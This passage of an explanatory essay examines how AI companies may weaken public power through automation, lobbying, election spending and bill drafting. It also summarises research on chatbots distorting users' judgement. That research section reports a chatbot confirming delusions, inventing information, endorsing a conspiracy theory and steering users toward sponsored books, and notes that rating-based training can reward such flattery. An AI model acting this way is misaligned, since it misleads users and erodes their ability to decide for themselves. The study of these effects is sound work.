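The evidence on the amount of money at stake is weaker but supports the same conclusion. The gap between men's and women's exposure to the science careers advertisement was large at the ages where women were most expensive to reach relative to men.

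The profit motive can therefore lead a company to cause harm when the company bears too few of the consequences, even if nobody involved is prejudiced or wants political control. But harm does not require a profit motive, because a savings target or a government's fear of protest can have similar effects. Taking an AI system out of private ownership removes the shareholders' claim on its earnings, but it makes the people the system harms safer only if the new owner has a reason to avoid harming them.

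## From harm to loss of public power

People harmed by a company can often force it to change. Workers can strike, customers can leave, and voters can elect a government that tightens the law. The critics' fifth premise is that AI companies are gaining power over work, information and lawmaking, so the public is losing these ways to force change.

This premise is separate from the claim that AI products do harm. A factory that pollutes a river harms its neighbours, but they keep some power over it as long as they can sue, vote and speak out. A company that gave everyone excellent free advice might harm nobody for years, yet leave people with no alternative if the advice later got worse.

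Power also affects the returned share, because courts, lawmakers and customers largely determine how much of the harm comes back to a company. Suppose a product does $300 million of harm, and a proposed law would raise the returned share from 10% to 40%. If the company kept selling the product unchanged, the law would cost it another $90 million. Spending $5 million to oppose the law would then be profitable if it raised the chance of the law's defeat by more than about six percentage points.

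### Three kinds of disempowerment

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to influence the economy, the law or their own decisions. Each kind has a harmless lookalike.

| Kind | What people lose | A similar case that is not disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | The ability to influence companies by withholding work or money | An accountant lets software do her data entry and keeps a job she could leave for another |
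| Political | The ability to change the law through votes, protest or the courts | A campaign group loses a fair referendum and can try again |
| Personal judgement | The ability to form accurate beliefs and act on one's own values | A driver relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to read a map |

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar navigation example. Someone who gets GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but she still sees the world accurately and goes where she wants. The same is true of someone who freely hands a chore to an AI assistant and never does it again. The GPS user's position would be different if she could travel only to places the navigation company approved of.

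### Steering technology towards replacing workers

Workers can bargain because employers need them. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that powerful people choose the direction of technology and often choose machines that reduce employers' need for workers. A new machine can take over tasks that people used to do or create new tasks for them. Wages rise widely when new tasks keep pace with automation and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

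In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Acemoglu (2023) says that American industry both automated work and created new tasks for workers from the 1950s to the early 1970s, but has used digital technology mostly for automation since about 1980. He estimates that automation accounts for more than half, and perhaps three quarters, of the rise in American wage inequality. That estimate covers earlier technologies such as industrial robots and office software, so it shows how automation can affect wages but doesn't measure AI's effect.

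*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two hypothetical AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair. The other suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork. Both could keep planes flying, but the first makes the mechanics' training worthless to the airline, which could replace them within days if they went on strike.

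The three economists think profit only partly explains why companies favour the first kind of tool. Leading firms expect to earn more from automating expertise than from making it more valuable. But past investment also pushes later research towards automation, and many AI researchers regard a machine that exceeds all human abilities as their field's highest goal.

Automation can be profitable even when it makes people worse off overall. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 and an AI system could do her work for $48,000. Replacing her saves the company $2,000. If the best job she can find elsewhere pays $40,000, she loses $10,000, and she and the company together are $8,000 worse off.

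The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can identify "pro-worker" technology in advance. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he points out that universal education made literacy less scarce, which reduced the pay of the few who could already read, but nobody calls it bad for workers. He thinks economists should show what the market fails to price before they ask governments to promote one kind of AI over another. The clerk's loss is one candidate, but it arises only when a job pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere, so it doesn't justify resisting automation in general.

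AI's effect on employment is still modest. In August 2026 Acemoglu told Fortune that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed (Lichtenberg 2026, *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). Revelio Labs has since reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre jobs worldwide are 5.3% below their 2023 peak. This decline is still far from the situation Acemoglu fears most, in which half or more of the population has no work. He doubts liberal democracy could survive that.

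### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from employers to the whole of society. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. These institutions also serve people because they need them. Companies need workers, whose wages make them customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law without force.
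3. AI that does this work better and more cheaply removes the need.
4. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to rivals that don't.
5. Power in one area helps to win power in another, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying.
6. People eventually have too little influence to command resources or change what happens to them.

Workers can lose economic power through ordinary business decisions, without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay $10 million in wages, which workers spend evenly across all of them. One company replaces its staff with AI that costs $6 million. It saves $4 million, and its sales fall by only $10,000 because its former workers have less to spend, so the change is profitable. Every other company has the same reason to do it. If they all do, workers lose $10 billion of income. The companies may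 still find buyers, because the people who own the AI have more to spend, but workers then have little influence over what the economy produces.

For governments, the closest precedent is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states can ignore the public, but the evidence is less clear. Norway has remained a strong democracy despite its oil wealth, and Haber and Menaldo found in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Even an oil state, however, needs people to run its offices and staff its army, so a government that used AI for both would have no precedent.

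Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They don't reject redistribution as a remedy, but they think it would need to be accompanied by stronger democratic institutions.

### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The figures below are invented.

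| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income in the economy | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary people's income | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Their share of the total | 60% | 12% | 12% |
| Price of food, housing and energy | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Amount of these they could buy | 60 | 120 | 30 |

In the middle column, people can buy twice as much as today, and many would happily accept a smaller share of the economy in return. But they might have too little power left to prevent a move to the last column, where economic growth is the same but AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

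This is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't quantify it. They also report that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, which suggests that the process had hardly begun when they wrote. In his testimony, however, Acemoglu describes a fall in labour's share since the 1990s and attributes it partly to automation.

### What AI companies spend on politics

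Political influence is easier to observe. Financial Times figures, summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, show how quickly the newer AI companies have increased their federal lobbying. The 2025 amounts are calculated from the growth digi.no reports.

| Company | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | About $6.5 million |
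| Microsoft | About $5 million | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | About $1.2 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | Just over $1.1 million | $2.22 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links a rise in AI companies' lobbying spending that quarter to the prospect of tighter regulation. These sums are tiny for the companies, and Anthropic's $3.53 million was about an hour's revenue.

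Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections. Some of that money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

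The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself has given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

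The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $21.3 million on his primary, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Leading the Future opposed Bores and he lost, even though Public First spent more to support him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

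The general election went badly for both networks. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, though White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI spending on her at nearly $4.1 million. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White also found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Much of the groups' money came from cryptocurrency companies, including more than $64 million in Ohio's Senate race.

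These losses are evidence that AI companies can't simply buy elections, but they don't show that voters were punishing AI money. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans, in an election where Democrats did very well across the country. The results are also weak evidence of what the companies gain from candidates who win. By late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge reports, and Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. A donation to a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it may make her more willing to take the donor's calls. Any effect would appear later, in the laws Congress passes.

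### Who writes the rules

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which officials or legislators end up serving the industry they oversee. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems lawmakers work on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews help identify routes to capture but can't measure how often companies succeed.

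Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks even the word "capture" is misleading, because large companies help create the rules in the first place. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives this view some support. After Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators of AI models would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

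A company may draft a bill because it understands the technology better than legislators do, or because it wants rules it can accept. Both could be true of Anthropic, which has also supported groups that favour tighter regulation. For the public, the motive matters less than whether other people can read and change the draft before it becomes law. In this case they could do so only after a leak, and the company then conceded one point.

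### Kasy's case for democratic control

Maximilian Kasy argues that the public should have a direct say in what AI systems optimise. He expects companies to put profit first, so he wants outsiders to change the companies' incentives or choose the systems' objectives themselves. The groups he lists that could do this include unions that can strike, journalists and campaigners who can organise boycotts, and governments that can tax, legislate and sue.

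Kasy also argues on moral grounds that if self-government is valuable in itself, it should extend to economic decisions that shape people's lives, and the people an AI system affects most should have the most say in its objective. Most people accept that citizens should control their government, but also that owners should control the workplaces where citizens spend much of their lives, a division Kasy considers a historical accident.

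Under Kasy's approach, before a hospital used the software that ranked patients by predicted cost, patients and staff might have debated whether it should predict cost or illness. They would also have needed access to the data and enough computing power to build an alternative, which is why he wants democratic control of data and computing as well as objectives. He doesn't think individual ownership of data would be enough, partly because, as in the example of Ann and Ben, Ann can sell information that reveals Ben's secrets.

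*Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI*, a review of Kasy's 2025 book in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls for seizing control from the technology companies. Kasy's 2024 paper leaves room for less drastic measures, because it advocates democratic decisions at many levels of society, not only in national governments. That may be wise, since the benefits scandals show the harm a government can do with a badly chosen objective. But local control has problems too. A majority of patients could choose an objective that neglects people with a rare disease, and few patients have time to vote on every piece of software a hospital uses.

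### Handing judgement to a chatbot

People need to be able to think for themselves to use any of these powers well. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and for signs that this had happened.

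| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

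The last column includes both moderate and severe cases. The signs included users acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and users sending personal messages it had written and then expressing regret, with typical comments such as "it wasn't me".

The rates vary by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software, the most common subject. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs if its users behaved like Claude's.

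Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The classifications are also approximate. The AI model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a one-level error could turn a mild case into a moderate one.

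The study's definition of disempowerment also doesn't require a lasting loss of power. It covers someone who sends a message that doesn't reflect her values, even if she could easily write her own next time. The study counted conversations and didn't follow people over time, so it can't show whether anyone became permanently less able to decide for herself.

Two other findings are more worrying. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average, so training on ratings could encourage such conversations, as it can encourage flattery. These conversations also became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the cause is unclear because the people sending feedback may have changed.

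Many of these users invited the influence, unlike the readers whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored books. They asked what to say to a partner, or pressed the chatbot to confirm what they already believed. People can defer to an adviser, such as a good doctor, without losing power, but they do lose it when the adviser leads them to act against their own values or on false beliefs.

### Voters against data centres

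The strongest evidence that the public still has power over AI companies comes from local votes on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures in favour of data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of large developments. Six earlier local votes had also gone against data centres.

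Thirty-one of the 40 results were legally binding. The places that voted weren't typical, since opponents often put such questions on the ballot themselves. But the opposition seems to be widespread. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71% of people in Ohio supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Voters worried about electricity, water, noise and land use.

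These votes show that people can refuse a burden that would otherwise fall on them, even when some of the world's richest companies want to build. Some refusals may still have been unwise, because a town that bans data centres also gives up jobs and tax revenue. A town can keep out a building, but it can't vote on whether a model trained elsewhere will replace its workers, and the developer can look for another site. If enough towns refuse, though, building anywhere becomes more expensive, and companies have a reason to offer residents better terms.

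### Would shares, votes and cheap AI be enough?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the future. Researchers have observed lobbying, wage losses from earlier automation, and chatbot conversations that mislead some users, but nobody has observed an economy or a government that no longer needs people's work. Defenders of markets can accept that AI might create one and still argue that people would keep enough power through their property, their votes and the AI they use.

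People who own shares in AI companies would gain as machines replaced workers, but according to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine tenths of household-owned shares. A public fund could spread ownership more widely, as Norway's does with oil money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even wider ownership would preserve people's influence. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A modern investor can partly avoid the aristocrats' mistake by owning a small piece of every listed company, including new ones. She would share in the profits but have very little say in how the companies behave.

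Votes may protect people better. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in most rich democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that people can keep political power after employers stop needing them, but it is weaker evidence for a world where hardly anyone works. Today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves and whom the state still needs.

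Cheap AI could also help ordinary people use the power they have. A tenant can ask a chatbot to draft a complaint, and residents can use one to understand a 400-page planning application. Models that anyone can download, such as Apertus and Kimi K3.1 Pro, make it harder for a single company to take this help away. The developer behind the application will have AI too, and probably more of it, but the residents could never have afforded as many lawyers, so they may gain more from a cheap adviser than the developer gains from another expensive one.
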